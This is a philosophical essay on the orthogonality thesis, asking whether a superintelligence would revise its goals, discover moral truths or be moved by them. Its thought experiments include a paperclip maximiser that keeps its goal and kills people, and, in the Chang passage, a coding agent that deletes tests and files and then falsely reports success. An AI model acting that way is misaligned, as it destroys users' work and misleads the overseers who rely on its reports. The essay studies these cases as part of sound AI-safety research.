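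He is more confident that it would rarely revise its final goal, for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead would judge the change by how many paperclips would result. It would therefore nearly always keep its present goal, except in response to certain threats and bargains.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser could not look beyond its narrow view and recognise, by some more fundamental measure of value, that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have been a paperclip maximiser. Its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal, then pursue that".

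He later admits that this answer has "a bit of circularity to it". He assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal of making paperclips, which is part of what he set out to defend. If there were moral truths that every sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and obey, no superintelligence could keep such a goal for long.

The circularity matters less if the assumption has separate support. Yudkowsky's argument from questions of fact provides some, because a machine that carries out the plan with the highest paperclip count would also judge a plan to rewrite its own goal by its paperclip count. A critic would have to explain why improving the machine's predictions would make it start scoring plans by a different standard. Müller and Cannon do not describe how this would happen and rely mainly on the fact that it happens in people.

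### Considering a claim and accepting it

Häggström also finds an ambiguity in the complaint about AlphaGo+++. A thought may be "accessible" to an AI in the weak sense that the AI can consider whether it is true, or in the strong sense that the AI can also come to accept it. A superintelligence can access every thought on Müller and Cannon's list in the weak sense, because humans can consider all of them. But an intelligent agent does not accept every thought it considers. For example, a more intelligent agent is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese.

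If a moral claim is false, the program might fail to accept it because the program is intelligent. One of the claims on the list is that killing all humans has negative utility, all else being equal. Häggström argues that for an agent that cares only about Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins. If killing everyone left the number of wins unchanged, the killing would have zero utility, so the program would be right to reject the claim.

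This works for "utility", which in decision theory does mean a score on an agent's own scale. It works less well for ordinary moral claims, because someone who says killing people is wrong is not making a prediction about Go. Häggström sees this difficulty and tries other interpretations. If the claim means that killing everyone would break more of the Ten Commandments, or would reduce the world's balance of pleasure over suffering, the program could accept it and carry on, because its goal involves neither. He grants that the outcome could be different if there were an objectively true morality that intelligent agents could discover and would be compelled to act on. The dispute about what "intelligence" means then becomes one about morality and motivation.

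Müller and Cannon consider rescuing the standard argument by assuming that no goal is better than any other, so reflection could not reveal a better one. They object that people who warn about AI neither state nor defend this assumption, and that it would prevent them from even discussing whether human extinction would be bad. Häggström calls this "a pretty bad straw man", since he is highly sceptical of objective moral truths and still debates ethics almost every day. His account of the Go program does not need the assumption, because the program could go on choosing moves by their effect on its chances of winning even if some goals were better than others.

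That also suggests that the two groups of thoughts differ in whether they bear on the program's chances of winning. Bribery, staying switched on and killing opponents all affect those chances, whereas the honour of winning fairly does not. Müller and Cannon misplace one thought, "consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones", which they list among those the program supposedly could not have. An agent with inconsistent goals might undo its own work, so even a program that cared only about Go would have reason to accept that consistent goals are better.

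### Can a fixed goal guide an open-ended mind?

The general in Müller and Cannon's comparison keeps revising her plans for winning the war but never asks whether her side ought to win. In their other example, an adult lets a child win at chess because the point is for both to enjoy the game. Winning was only a means to that enjoyment, so the adult gives it up when it stops helping. Both cases show that flexible problem-solving involves changing one's instrumental goals, but not that it involves changing one's final goals.

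*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* offers a different reason for thinking that flexible intelligence cannot have one fixed goal. An agent in the real world has far too many options to examine. If each word of a 500-word answer can be any of 10,000 words, there are 10,000^500 = 10^2000 possible answers, and no computer could score them all. An intelligent system must therefore focus on the few options that are relevant. AI researchers call the difficulty of doing this the frame problem. According to the paper, organisms do it with many separate values, each responding to particular circumstances. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before any poison can kill it. Language models do it by learning from human writing which continuations people would find plausible, useful and acceptable.

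The paper argues that judging everything by one measure, such as the number of paperclips, would bring the problem back. The machine could not list the obstacles to its plan, such as hurricanes, termites and software bugs. If it replaced wood with metal to stop the termites, it would then have to deal with rust.

This is a good argument against an agent that finds the best possible plan, but a paperclip maximiser could be dangerous without being perfect. A system that chooses one word at a time scores 10,000 words at each of 500 steps, which makes 5 million scores instead of 10^2000. The scores must reflect what is likely to work, but that could mean what is likely to produce paperclips. AlphaZero handles the huge number of possible games in roughly this way, by learning which moves tend to lead to a win and concentrating on them. The world is much harder to predict than a board game, but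 factory managers deal with rust and termites without listing every obstacle, and they use much the same rules of thumb whether the factory makes paperclips or medicine.

The paper may be right about systems that learn their rules of thumb from people. It predicts that a language model asked to design a paperclip factory would never suggest human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training would make the idea plausible. But that result would apply to one way of building AI, and would not show that every efficient way of judging relevance must include human values.

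Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, treats pursuing a goal and questioning it as separable functions. Chang imagines a coding agent that is told to clean up a software project. It deletes the project's tests, removes inconvenient files and reports success. Chang argues that a system with a fixed objective does not gain the authority to question that objective by pursuing it harder, so designers must add a separate layer. Before the system acts, this layer determines how far ahead to look, whom the actions will affect and what could not be undone.

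Chang bases this separation partly on Bostrom's thesis, so the separation can't also be evidence for the thesis. In the example, a more intelligent agent would probably realise that nobody wanted the tests deleted, without needing an extra layer. But realising this would protect the tests only if the agent cared about what its users wanted. An agent that cared only about having few files would understand their wishes just as well and still delete the tests.

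### What human reflection shows

The best evidence for Müller and Cannon's view is that humans, the only generally intelligent beings they can point to, do revise their goals. But people also have many competing desires, which they understand poorly. Bostrom suggests that people often let their goals drift because they don't know precisely what those goals are. Häggström goes further and suggests that human flexibility may be a symptom of confusion. People try out one purpose after another until something suits them, whereas a paperclip maximiser would know exactly what it wanted. Since humans have both general intelligence and competing, poorly understood desires, we can't tell from their behaviour alone which of the two leads them to revise their goals.

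Bostrom gives the example of someone who decides to have a child. She may not particularly like children now, but she expects to love this one for its own sake. This looks like a change of final goal, and a sensible person can choose it. Bostrom points out that she may already want to become someone who cares about another person in this way, or may want the experience of being a parent. If so, an existing desire leads her to acquire the new one. A machine that wanted only paperclips would have no such desire to lead it to a new goal.

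Open-ended problem-solving seems to require the ability to think about one's final goals, but not a tendency to replace them. An agent that couldn't understand criticism of its goal would be worse at predicting people, so Müller and Cannon are right that a superintelligence would be capable of moral reflection. Whether that reflection changed its goal would depend on what else it cared about, unless moral truths can motivate an agent by themselves. This answers the charge that the standard argument is invalid, because both premises can use "intelligence" to mean the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of unfamiliar situations. That ability would make a system hard to control and does not obviously restrict its goals.

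The objection has more force against predictions about particular machines. Developers do not write a neural network's goal on a separate line of code, and the trained system may have many loosely connected aims, as a person does. Reflection could change such a system a great deal, and not necessarily for the better. Müller and Cannon themselves allow that a superintelligence might conclude that human extinction is ethically best. *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* raises the possibility that the habit of questioning every assumption might lead an intelligent agent to nihilism. If no goal is rationally required, the agent could adopt almost any goal, though it would not regard any as ultimate.

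Following a suggestion from Armstrong, Häggström pictures an AI's goal as a point that moves through the space of possible goals as the AI reflects. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the point could come to rest almost anywhere. If every sufficiently intelligent agent must discover and obey the same morality, there is only one resting point. There might instead be none, so that the goal never stops changing, or a moderate number. If there are a moderate number, designers could not give an AI any lasting goal they liked. They would have to find out which resting points were good for people, and then start the AI with a goal that its own reflection would move to one of them.

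## Would a superintelligence discover moral truths?

The idea that all superintelligences would converge on the same goal relies on moral realism. Häggström (2019), in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, examined moral realism as one of four possible weaknesses in the standard theory of AI goals, which combines the orthogonality thesis with instrumental convergence.

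### Four premises

The argument from moral realism is a fuller version of the motivating belief objection. It has four premises:

1. There are moral truths, which hold whatever anyone thinks or wants.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent would come to know them.
3. Knowing them would give the agent some motivation to act on them.
4. That motivation would outweigh all the agent's other goals.

It follows that any sufficiently intelligent agent would act morally, whatever goal it started with. If the premises hold for every possible agent, then no superintelligence could keep a goal that conflicts with morality, and the weak form of the orthogonality thesis faces a serious objection. The argument that agents would preserve their goals does not answer this objection, because the fourth premise implies that moral considerations would override the original goal.

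Häggström calls this combination of views the "Moral Realism Tall Order". It consists of moral realism, "moral cognitivism" and "moral internalism". By cognitivism he means that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what the true morality is, although philosophers usually use the word for the view that moral claims purport to state facts. By internalism he means the strong view that an agent that knows the true morality is compelled to act on it, which covers both the third and fourth premises. He is sceptical of the Tall Order. He remarks on how benign the universe would be if it were true, since the laws of nature would guarantee that any sufficiently intelligent arrangement of matter strove for the good.

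Moral realism is only the first of the argument's four premises. Suppose it is objectively wrong to turn people into paperclips. A superintelligent machine might never discover this, just as nobody will ever discover how many hairs Julius Caesar had when he died. It might also discover it and not care, or care a little and make the paperclips anyway. Someone who gave each premise a 70% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all four together only a 0.7⁴, or about 24%, chance.

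Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of philosophers specialising in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower. The survey did not ask about moral scepticism, the view that nobody can know moral truths, though Dung says it plays only a minor role in current debates. But a philosopher can reject scepticism about human moral knowledge without accepting the second premise, which concerns every sufficiently intelligent agent.

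### The comparison with mathematics

The case for the second premise often begins with mathematics, because prime numbers, like moral truths, can't be observed. A machine capable of taking over the world would have mastered calculus. It would also know modal truths, which concern what is possible or necessary, such as that nobody could be both married and a bachelor. If general reasoning can reach these truths, it would be odd if it failed only in ethics.

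This comparison also casts doubt on the appeal to imagination. We can imagine a machine that reasons brilliantly about everything except evolution, which it denies. But we would expect a real superintelligence to accept evolution, because the abilities it uses to reason about other subjects would lead it to the right answer. A superintelligent paperclip maximiser may be just as unlikely, even though it is as easy to imagine.

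Human history also seems to support this view. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet people use contraception, send money to strangers on other continents and give up moral views they once based on disgust. If reasoning took people beyond their evolved drives, it might also take a machine beyond the drives it acquired in training.

A reasoner has ways of catching mistakes in mathematics and science that may not be available in ethics. Some mistakes lead to contradictions. If someone claims that there is a largest prime number, a mathematician can multiply all the primes up to that number and add one. None of those primes divides the result, so there must be a larger prime. Other mistakes lead to false predictions. A machine that rejected evolution would keep making false predictions about fossils and about the genes that different species share. But a paperclip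 maximiser's goal can be free of contradictions and need not affect the machine's predictions.

Ethics may be more like the choice of axioms in geometry. Euclid assumed, in effect, that through any point not on a straight line there is exactly one parallel to that line. Nineteenth-century mathematicians showed that geometries without this assumption are just as consistent as his. A better mathematician can prove more theorems in each geometry, but can't prove which axioms to start from. Physicists can measure which geometry fits physical space, but nobody has found a comparable way to settle whether to value happiness or paperclips.

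The historical evidence is also limited, because the people who reasoned their way past their evolved drives already had some sympathy for others. Those who came to condemn slavery, for example, already cared about suffering and fairness, at least among people like themselves.

### Coherent minds that disagree

Chappell (2012), a moral realist, gives one of the clearest reasons to doubt the second premise. In *Knowing What Matters*, he imagines aliens who consider pain good in itself and find humans bizarre for denying it. He thinks the aliens are mistaken, but that their outlook could be consistent. He also thinks moral facts do not cause anything. Unlike a table, which causes people to see it, the badness of pain does not cause anyone to believe that pain is bad. Our moral beliefs have natural causes, such as evolution and upbringing.

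The philosopher Sharon Street uses these points against realism. If many moral outlooks are coherent and only one is true, it would be a remarkable coincidence for natural causes to have led us to the true one. She compares realists who trust their own moral beliefs to people who insist they have won the lottery. Chappell replies that we give every lottery ticket the same odds because the draw is random. The moral truth was not chosen at random, so we need not think that pain is as likely to be good as bad. He argues that we may use our own moral judgement to assess what evolution did to us. Social animals that cooperate and care for their young will tend to develop sympathy, and we already have reason to think sympathy is good. He admits that this reasoning is circular and will not persuade a sceptic, but he thinks no belief could be justified if we had to justify everything from scratch.

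He concludes that "moral knowledge can be had by those with the right kind of psychology". That psychology includes desires as well as rules of reasoning, because a mind that has it wants whatever is worth wanting for its own sake. He sees no neutral way to test whether a mind has this psychology. Two "logically omniscient" agents, neither of which had made any mistake in reasoning, might still disagree about pain because they began with different assumptions.

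This defense of human moral knowledge gives little reason to hope that a superintelligence would discover moral truths. A more intelligent agent will be better at removing inconsistencies from its outlook. But if many consistent outlooks are possible, it will usually end up with one close to its original outlook, so an agent that began far from the truth could reason perfectly and never reach it.

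A defender of the second premise may answer that reasoning does more than make existing beliefs consistent, because people sometimes simply come to see that something they wanted was not worth having. This does seem to happen, but the aliens could have the same experience of insight when they "see" that pain is good. The defender needs to explain why greater intelligence would make these insights true as well as compelling. That is especially hard if, as Chappell believes, moral facts have no effect on anyone's mind.

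Derek Parfit, a moral realist, held that people would not have deeply conflicting moral beliefs in ideal conditions, and argued that three major ethical traditions converge. But he granted that there could be people who disagreed radically even in those conditions. Actual human beings have much the same nature, so agreement among them would not show that every possible mind would agree.

The view that coherence justifies moral beliefs faces a further difficulty. The philosopher Kieran Setiya objects that it counts people with completely coherent but false moral beliefs as fully justified, according to a review of his book *Knowing Right from Wrong* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. By that standard, a superintelligence with a coherent belief that paperclips matter most would be justified, and further reflection would give it no reason to change its mind.

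Chappell compares moral beliefs with induction, the practice of expecting the future to resemble the past. Someone could take every sunrise as evidence that the sun will not rise tomorrow, and we could not argue them out of it without relying on induction ourselves, yet we still trust induction. The comparison helps a human realist, but moral beliefs differ from induction in a way that matters for machines. Developers would discard a machine that rejected induction because it would make terrible predictions. Selecting machines for their predictions would not remove one with the wrong moral assumptions, since it could predict as well as any other.

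Some realists, including Richard Boyd, think that goodness is a natural property that has effects. If goodness is something like whatever meets human needs, a superintelligence could study it as it studies health, and the second premise looks easy to satisfy. Street objects that another community might use "good" for a different property, and that no independent standard would show whose use was better. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) endorses the philosopher Timothy Williamson's reply, which asks why this should prevent both communities from stating truths that do not depend on anyone's mind. If Williamson is right, Street's example does not threaten realism. But a machine might then use "good" for whatever increases the number of paperclips, while knowing every truth about both that property and what humans call good.

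### Learning to care about others

Chappell treats a mind's moral starting point as separate from its general intelligence. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, suggests that the two develop together. He proposes a "root connection" between responding well to evidence and to morally relevant features of a situation, such as harm. If he is right, an intelligent system that lacked moral sensitivity would probably be worse at solving problems in general.

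His argument starts with how infants learn. An infant has to predict the people around it, and it predicts them better if it represents their goals and beliefs as different from its own. It also has to trust people before it has proof that they are reliable, or it could never find out whom to trust. By nine months, infants can work out others' goals from their behaviour. In their second year, they will help a stranger who is failing at a task, without encouragement or reward. Children of three or four will object to an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair. Children who understand other minds better also tend to get on better with other children.

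Railton adds that much of human intelligence is social. Two-year-old children are reportedly about as good as chimpanzees of the same age at solving problems alone. But the children spontaneously work together on tasks and share the rewards, and this willingness to cooperate makes language and accumulated knowledge possible.

He also cites research on psychopathy, a disorder that impairs people's response to moral considerations. Psychopathic people showed serious deficits in attention, impulse control and the ability to foresee bad outcomes for themselves as well as others. These deficits help explain why they struggle to keep to long-term plans. Two of the studies he cites, both from 2018, looked at psychopathy and general mental ability, one in men and one in adolescents in hospital.

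This evidence gives the root connection only weak support. Poor attention and impulse control could damage both moral development and problem-solving, even if neither depended on the other. Psychopathic people who cope well are less likely to be in hospital, so a study of patients may exaggerate any link between psychopathy and low ability. Railton himself mentions people with "Machiavellian" personalities, who can be quite intelligent and do well for a long time by taking advantage of others.

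He answers that exploiting a community is easier than building one. In trust games, experiments in which players can gain by relying on each other, Machiavellian people are more likely to choose the strategy that economists would call rational. But no known human community plays mainly that way, and the communities that cooperate most effectively depart from it the most. He argues that driverless cars that share their data would learn to drive safely much faster than cars that each keep their data to gain an advantage.

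But a community of paperclip maximisers could share data too. They would all want the same thing, so they could trust one another completely and would have no reason to care about anyone else. A superintelligence could create such a community by copying itself. An infant, by contrast, depends for years on people whose interests differ from its own.

The argument must also show that understanding other people leads to valuing them. Railton says that an artificial system could simulate other people's states of mind without sharing their feelings, if it could model those states and give "intrinsic weight" to their goals. To predict people well, a system has to model their states of mind, but it doesn't have to give their goals intrinsic weight. A paperclip maximiser could therefore predict a strike over unfair pay without caring about fairness. Dung similarly replies that skill at moral reasoning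 is separate from final goals.

*Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* argues that even if sophisticated learning produces our moral intuitions, philosophers should not rely on them without giving reasons to trust them. This also bears on the second premise. We should expect a system that learns by predicting people and cooperating with them to acquire intuitions that are useful for those tasks, but we would need a further argument to show that the intuitions are true.

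### A proof meant to bind every agent

If a moral principle followed from the mere fact of having goals, the starting point would not matter. The American philosopher Alan Gewirth claimed to have found such a principle in *Reason and Morality* (1978). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*, every agent must reason roughly as follows:

1. I act for a purpose, so I consider that purpose good, in the sense of worth achieving.
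2. Whatever my purpose is, I need freedom and well-being to achieve it. They are therefore necessary goods for me.
3. So I must have freedom and well-being.
4. So other agents ought not to interfere with my having them. In other words, I have a right to them.
5. I have this right simply because I am an agent with purposes.
6. So all agents with purposes have the same right.

Gewirth concluded that every agent should respect the freedom and well-being of those its actions affect, as well as its own. He claimed that any agent who denies these moral rights contradicts itself; he did not claim to derive the rights from facts about agents. A paperclip maximiser has a purpose, so the argument should apply to it. If the argument works, the paperclip maximiser's outlook is incoherent, and a sufficiently careful reasoner would notice this.

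A course handout from Pomona College (2019) presents the fourth step as a proof by contradiction. If I deny that others ought not to interfere, I must accept that it is permissible for me to be without freedom and well-being. But I have already accepted that I must have them, so the denial is false. The handout defends the fifth step in a similar way. If I said I had rights only because I was American, I would have to accept that I would have none if I were not American, even though I would still be an agent who needed them.

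The standard objection is that the fourth step changes the meaning of "must". In the third step, "must" means that I can't succeed without freedom and well-being. A tomato plant must have water in the same sense, and we can add without contradiction that it is permissible to leave the plant dry. A paperclip maximiser could likewise say, "I need freedom to make paperclips, and I will fight anyone who tries to take it away, but nobody has a duty to leave me alone." Since it hasn't claimed a right for itself, consistency doesn't require it to grant that right to others.

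The same problem arises if "ought" in the fourth step means only that interference would be bad for my plans. I must then accept that my interference would be bad for other agents' plans, but this gives me no reason not to interfere. A chess player who needs her queen to win can know that her opponent needs his, and still capture his queen without contradicting herself.

Bauhn (2024), in *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights*, defends Gewirth but grants that an interest in other people's plans is not enough, because a prudent agent might manipulate or coerce them. Bauhn replies that a prudent agent knows its purposes may change, so it wants to be able to succeed at whatever it may want later. It therefore comes to think of itself as an agent in general, and claims only what every agent needs. This argument is more plausible for people than for a machine that expects to want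 paperclips forever. Even if an agent does expect its purposes to change, its reason to protect its own future options does not by itself give it a reason to protect anyone else's.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, used a computer to check a version of Gewirth's argument. They translated it into formal logic, fixed some minor problems and reconstructed it as logically valid. They relied on definitions of notions such as agency, obligation and rights, and said that they did not aim to defend the theory. A computer can verify that a conclusion follows from given premises and definitions, but a critic can still reject the definition or premise used to derive a right from a need.

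In *Safety without alignment*, Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023) want to base AI safety on Gewirth's argument. They expect that an AI's alignment with human values may fade as it develops, while its rationality can only increase. An AI that respected people because logic required it to would therefore become safer as it became more intelligent. They propose to experiment with systems that combine a theorem prover with learned components, in an environment where the systems can only prove theorems. The proposal would remove a serious worry about superintelligence if Gewirth were right, but a better reasoner would also be more likely to find any mistake in his argument.

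*Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) offers another argument from the nature of reason. If reasons justify my action, they must justify the same action for anyone to whom they apply. So I must be able to believe rationally that my reasons would still hold if everyone who had them acted as I do. This test counts against many lies, because a lie works only while people generally expect the truth. But it does not clearly count against turning people into paperclips, because if every agent with the paperclip maximiser's reasons acted on them, there would be even more paperclips.

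### A mind with no moral leanings

These views make different predictions about a highly intelligent mind that reasons well and has purposes but begins with no moral beliefs or concern for others.

| View | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Moral truths are like mathematical ones | The mind discovers them once it is intelligent enough, and so does every other such mind. |
| Chappell | Its outlook becomes more coherent, but it has no reliable way to find the moral truth. |
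| Goodness is a natural property | It learns everything about what humans call good, but might use the word for something else. |
| Railton | It may acquire moral sensitivity if it starts with curiosity and some trust, and learns by cooperating with others. |
| Gewirth | It must accept other agents' rights as soon as it reasons consistently about its own purposes. |

Railton's prediction concerns a mind already disposed to trust and cooperate. That disposition is a leaning of the kind Chappell thinks a mind needs, so the mind is not really blank. On Gewirth's view, even an agent of ordinary intelligence should be able to follow the proof, but many philosophers have studied it without being convinced, which is awkward for him.

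In principle, an experiment could distinguish between some of these views. Researchers could train many machines with different goals, make them steadily more capable, and see whether their moral conclusions converged. The machines would have to be trained without human writing, since otherwise they might agree only because they had all absorbed human opinions. Today's language models learn from human writing, so their moral knowledge can't settle the matter. Convergence among machines that had never read a human argument would be much better evidence for the second premise, though they might have converged on a shared mistake.

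## Would knowing moral truths make an AI act on them?

Suppose a superintelligent paperclip maximiser discovers that turning people into paperclips is objectively wrong. Whether it would stop depends on how moral knowledge affects motivation.

According to *Against Coercion* (2026), if moral truths are real in the way that mathematical truths are, there is "a decent chance" that humans and AI will come to share moral values. A future AI that was a genuine moral agent would then adopt the objective values even if its designers wanted it to have others. But *Against Coercion* also points out that moral laws, unlike physical laws, can be broken. A machine could know that murder is wrong and still commit murder if nothing motivated it to act on that knowledge.

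### Three views of moral motivation

Internalists think that a sincere moral judgement motivates whoever makes it. Dung defines the strong version as the view that, necessarily, anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something has a reason or is motivated to do it. Having a reason is different from being motivated. A smoker has a reason to quit even on a day when she has no wish to, and a superintelligence could have an excellent reason to spare humanity but no motive to. Dung concentrates on the claim about motivation because only that claim helps to predict what a machine would do.

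Conditional internalism makes the weaker claim that a sincere moral judgement motivates anyone who also meets some condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. These conditions are hard to apply to machines. No paperclip maximiser is psychologically normal by human standards. If practical rationality includes caring about what is worth caring about, a paperclip maximiser lacks that too, and conditional internalism implies nothing about its motives. If practical rationality is only skill at choosing means, the maximiser has it, and conditional internalism implies, as the strong view does, that any sincere moral judgement it made would motivate it. The phrase "genuine moral agent" in *Against Coercion* works like another such condition, so the hope depends on whether every superintelligence would have to be a genuine moral agent.

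Externalists think that a moral judgement motivates only someone who has a suitable desire. Two doctors may both judge that they ought to work in a poor district, but if only one of them wants to do what is right, the judgement will motivate only that one to go. If externalism is true, an AI whose designers failed to give it such a desire could know moral truths without being motivated to act on them. As Dung points out, it would usually have no reason to acquire the desire either, since caring about morality would not serve the goal it already has.

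Internalists can reply that a good person's motives reliably follow her judgements. If an argument convinces her that she ought to vote for a different party, she will normally become inclined to vote for it. The philosopher Michael Smith argued that externalists can explain this only by giving her a general desire to do whatever is right. He thought this misdescribes good people, who care directly about things like fairness and their friends' welfare, and he called the general desire a fetish. But his argument is about people who are already good, so it does not show that learning moral truths would change a machine that was indifferent to them. Designers might also be happy for a machine to have a general desire to do whatever is right, even if that desire would be odd in a person.

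Many internalists also allow that other desires can outweigh the moral motive. Strong internalism implies that anyone who sincerely makes a moral judgment has some motivation to act on it, but that motivation may be too weak to determine what she does. Suppose a machine could make 10 billion extra paperclips by a process that would kill 1,000 people. If its moral motive makes each death count as much as the loss of a million paperclips, the deaths count as much as the loss of 1 billion, which is less than the gain, so the machine goes ahead. It would hold back only if each death counted for more than 10 million paperclips.

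### The amoralist machine

The standard argument against strong internalism appeals to the amoralist, a person who seems to make moral judgements but is indifferent to them. Dung's example is a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers, gives other people good ethical advice and says "I morally ought to do this" at the right moments, but has no motivation to do what she says she ought to. Dung suggests that psychopaths might be real amoralists.

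Strong internalists usually accept that such a professor could exist. They deny only that she sincerely judges that she ought to act. Some say she uses "ought" in an "inverted commas" sense, to mean roughly "what other people call obligatory". Others say she isn't fully competent with moral terms. On either account, her failure to make sincere moral judgements isn't due to a lack of intelligence.

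Dung then imagines a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and, without hesitation, turns everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism allows that a machine could do this. It implies only that the machine, having no moral motive, was not making a sincere moral judgement. Similarly, it is necessarily true that no bachelor is married, but a bachelor can still marry, after which he no longer counts as a bachelor.

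The argument that a superintelligence would know the moral truths, and so would sincerely believe them, depends on which of two things "moral knowledge" means. In an undemanding sense, a machine has moral knowledge if it can work out which acts are wrong and explain why. Great intelligence may well be enough for this if moral truths are like mathematical ones, but the professor has this kind of knowledge and it doesn't move her. In a demanding sense, moral knowledge requires sincere moral judgement, which always includes a motive if strong internalism is true. Showing that every superintelligence would have this second kind of knowledge takes a further argument. The comparison with mathematics doesn't provide one, because a person can understand a proof perfectly without wanting to do anything about it.

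Dung's reply addresses internalism as a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Someone could instead claim that grasping a moral truth produces a motive in any mind. If that were so, no amoralist could understand morality as well as the professor seems to, whatever we called her judgements. This claim would threaten the orthogonality thesis, but it needs evidence about how minds work, which an argument about the meaning of "moral judgement" can't provide.

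A further objection is that people often change their goals for moral reasons, so a superintelligence might too. Dung suggests that the human counterparts of an AI's final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people do not revise. This is not entirely convincing, since hunger strikers sometimes starve for a cause. But they still feel hungry, so one could say that they overrule the drive without getting rid of it. Dung also suggests that, unlike human goals, an AI's goals may be independent of its reasoning because of how developers train it.

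*From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), which classifies the abilities of language models, separates moral judgement from moral motivation. It defines moral judgement as the ability to evaluate moral situations, for example by detecting harm and applying principles such as fairness. It defines moral motivation as consistency between the principles a model states and what it does, including under stress. If good judgement guaranteed good motivation, there would be little point in testing both. However, the classification does not show how often a model has one without the other. Consistency is also not the same as goodness, since a model that declared that only paperclips matter and always acted accordingly would be perfectly consistent.

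### How many philosophers accept both realism and internalism?

The argument that a superintelligence must be moral depends on both moral realism and internalism. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey, in which 65.35% of metaethicists favored realism and 41.18% favored internalism, slightly fewer than the 44.80% who favored externalism.

These figures do not tell us how many metaethicists hold both views. Of every 100, about 65 are realists and 35 are not. If all 35 non-realists were internalists, only 6 or 7 of the 41 internalists would be realists. If every internalist were a realist, 41 people would hold both views. More exactly:

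- The smallest possible share is 65.35% + 41.18% − 100% = 6.53%.
- The largest possible share is 41.18%.

Even these limits are approximate, because they assume the same people answered both questions. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 1,719 philosophers of all specialisms answered the question about realism, but only 1,429 answered the one about moral motivation.

An earlier survey helps to narrow the range. PhilPapers' *Highest linear correlations* gives results for 931 philosophers surveyed in 2009, among whom moral realism and externalism had a correlation of 0.194. (A correlation of 0 means no linear association, and 1 means a perfect one.) If the same correlation held among metaethicists in 2020, and internalism is treated as the opposite of externalism, the share holding both realism and internalism would be about

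0.6535 × 0.4118 − 0.194 × √(0.6535 × 0.3465 × 0.4118 × 0.5882) ≈ 0.269 − 0.045 = 0.224

or 22%, instead of the 27% expected if the views were unrelated. This is only a rough estimate, since it applies a figure for philosophers in general to specialists eleven years later.

Hume's theory may explain why realists lean towards externalism. Realists usually think moral judgements are beliefs, so a realist who agrees with Hume has to give up strong internalism. A non-cognitivist doesn't have to, because an attitude such as disapproval may already involve a motive.

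Opinion on moral motivation is also unsettled. In the PhilPapers survey, 11.69% of the 1,429 philosophers who answered the question were undecided, and 6.30% thought it too unclear to answer. In comparable departments, support for internalism fell from 34.91% in 2009 to 29.63% in the later survey, while support for externalism rose from 29.75% to 33.18%.

The survey had no questions about whether internalists accepted the strong or the conditional version, or whether they thought moral motives always win. The share of metaethicists who accept everything the argument needs is therefore probably well below 22%. That share measures opinion among philosophers, not the probability that the argument is sound.

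### Bostrom's three routes without Hume

Bostrom describes three ways in which the orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and beliefs alone can motivate.

An agent's other desires might override the motivation that comes from its moral beliefs, as in the machine that counts each death as the loss of a million paperclips. This is possible unless moral motives necessarily outweigh all others, and ordinary internalism does not imply that they do.

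A highly intelligent AI might also lack the beliefs that would motivate it to act morally. Bostrom supposes, for the sake of argument, that there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them. Even then, an agent could be superb at planning but lack a faculty it needs to understand those facts. A deaf engineer, for instance, might design an excellent concert hall from measurements without ever hearing music.

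This second route may be narrower than Bostrom suggests. Suppose that the following claims are all true:

1. Moral truths motivate anyone who comprehends them.
2. Human behaviour depends so much on moral truths that nobody can predict it accurately without comprehending them.
3. An AI with a goal that would seriously harm people must predict their behaviour accurately, because they will try to stop it.

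An AI able to carry out a harmful plan would then acquire a motive to abandon it. A superintelligence could still count sand on an uninhabited planet, but the part of Bostrom's graph for intelligent agents with harmful goals would be mostly empty. An AI might be an exception if it were so powerful that human resistance made no difference, or if it worked somewhere so remote that nobody noticed until too late. But it would probably have to deal with people before it became that powerful.

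The second claim is the weakest. To predict what someone will do, an AI needs to know what she thinks is right, which may not be what is right. An anthropologist can predict that villagers will refuse to cut down a sacred tree without deciding whether cutting it down would be wrong. Where people's moral beliefs are false, predictions based on the moral truth would be less accurate than predictions based on those beliefs. Perhaps moral truths shaped some of people's moral beliefs, but an AI could learn the beliefs directly from what people say and do. If learning them counts as comprehending moral truths, the first claim becomes doubtful, since people often understand a moral code well without being moved to follow it.

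The argument does show that Bostrom can't assume a superintelligence could lack just any faculty. The missing faculty must be one that an agent never needs for prediction or planning. If moral insight came from the same abilities as general problem-solving, as Railton suspects, a superintelligence could not easily lack it.

Bostrom's third route is a mind so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires. He calls it an "optimization process", meaning a system that steers the world towards some result. Natural selection, for example, produced eyes and wings without beliefs or desires. But natural selection doesn't plan, and Bostrom does not show that a process without beliefs could plan as well as a superintelligence. This route is also of little use for defending the ordinary paperclip maximiser, because its probabilities and utility function work much like beliefs and desires.

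### Truths that would motivate everyone

In the Arbital article, Yudkowsky considers what he calls "universalist moral internalism", the view that what is right must by definition motivate every being that understands it. This is more ambitious than the internalism of most modern philosophers. As he understands it, their view is roughly that if I call an act morally right, I am partly claiming that it motivates me. That leaves open whether it would motivate a machine.

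That view creates a conflict, because the following three claims cannot all be true:

- **Indifference:** an intelligent agent could fully understand what is right and have no motive to do it.
- **Universal motivation:** what is right motivates everyone who understands it.
- **Rightness:** some things are right.

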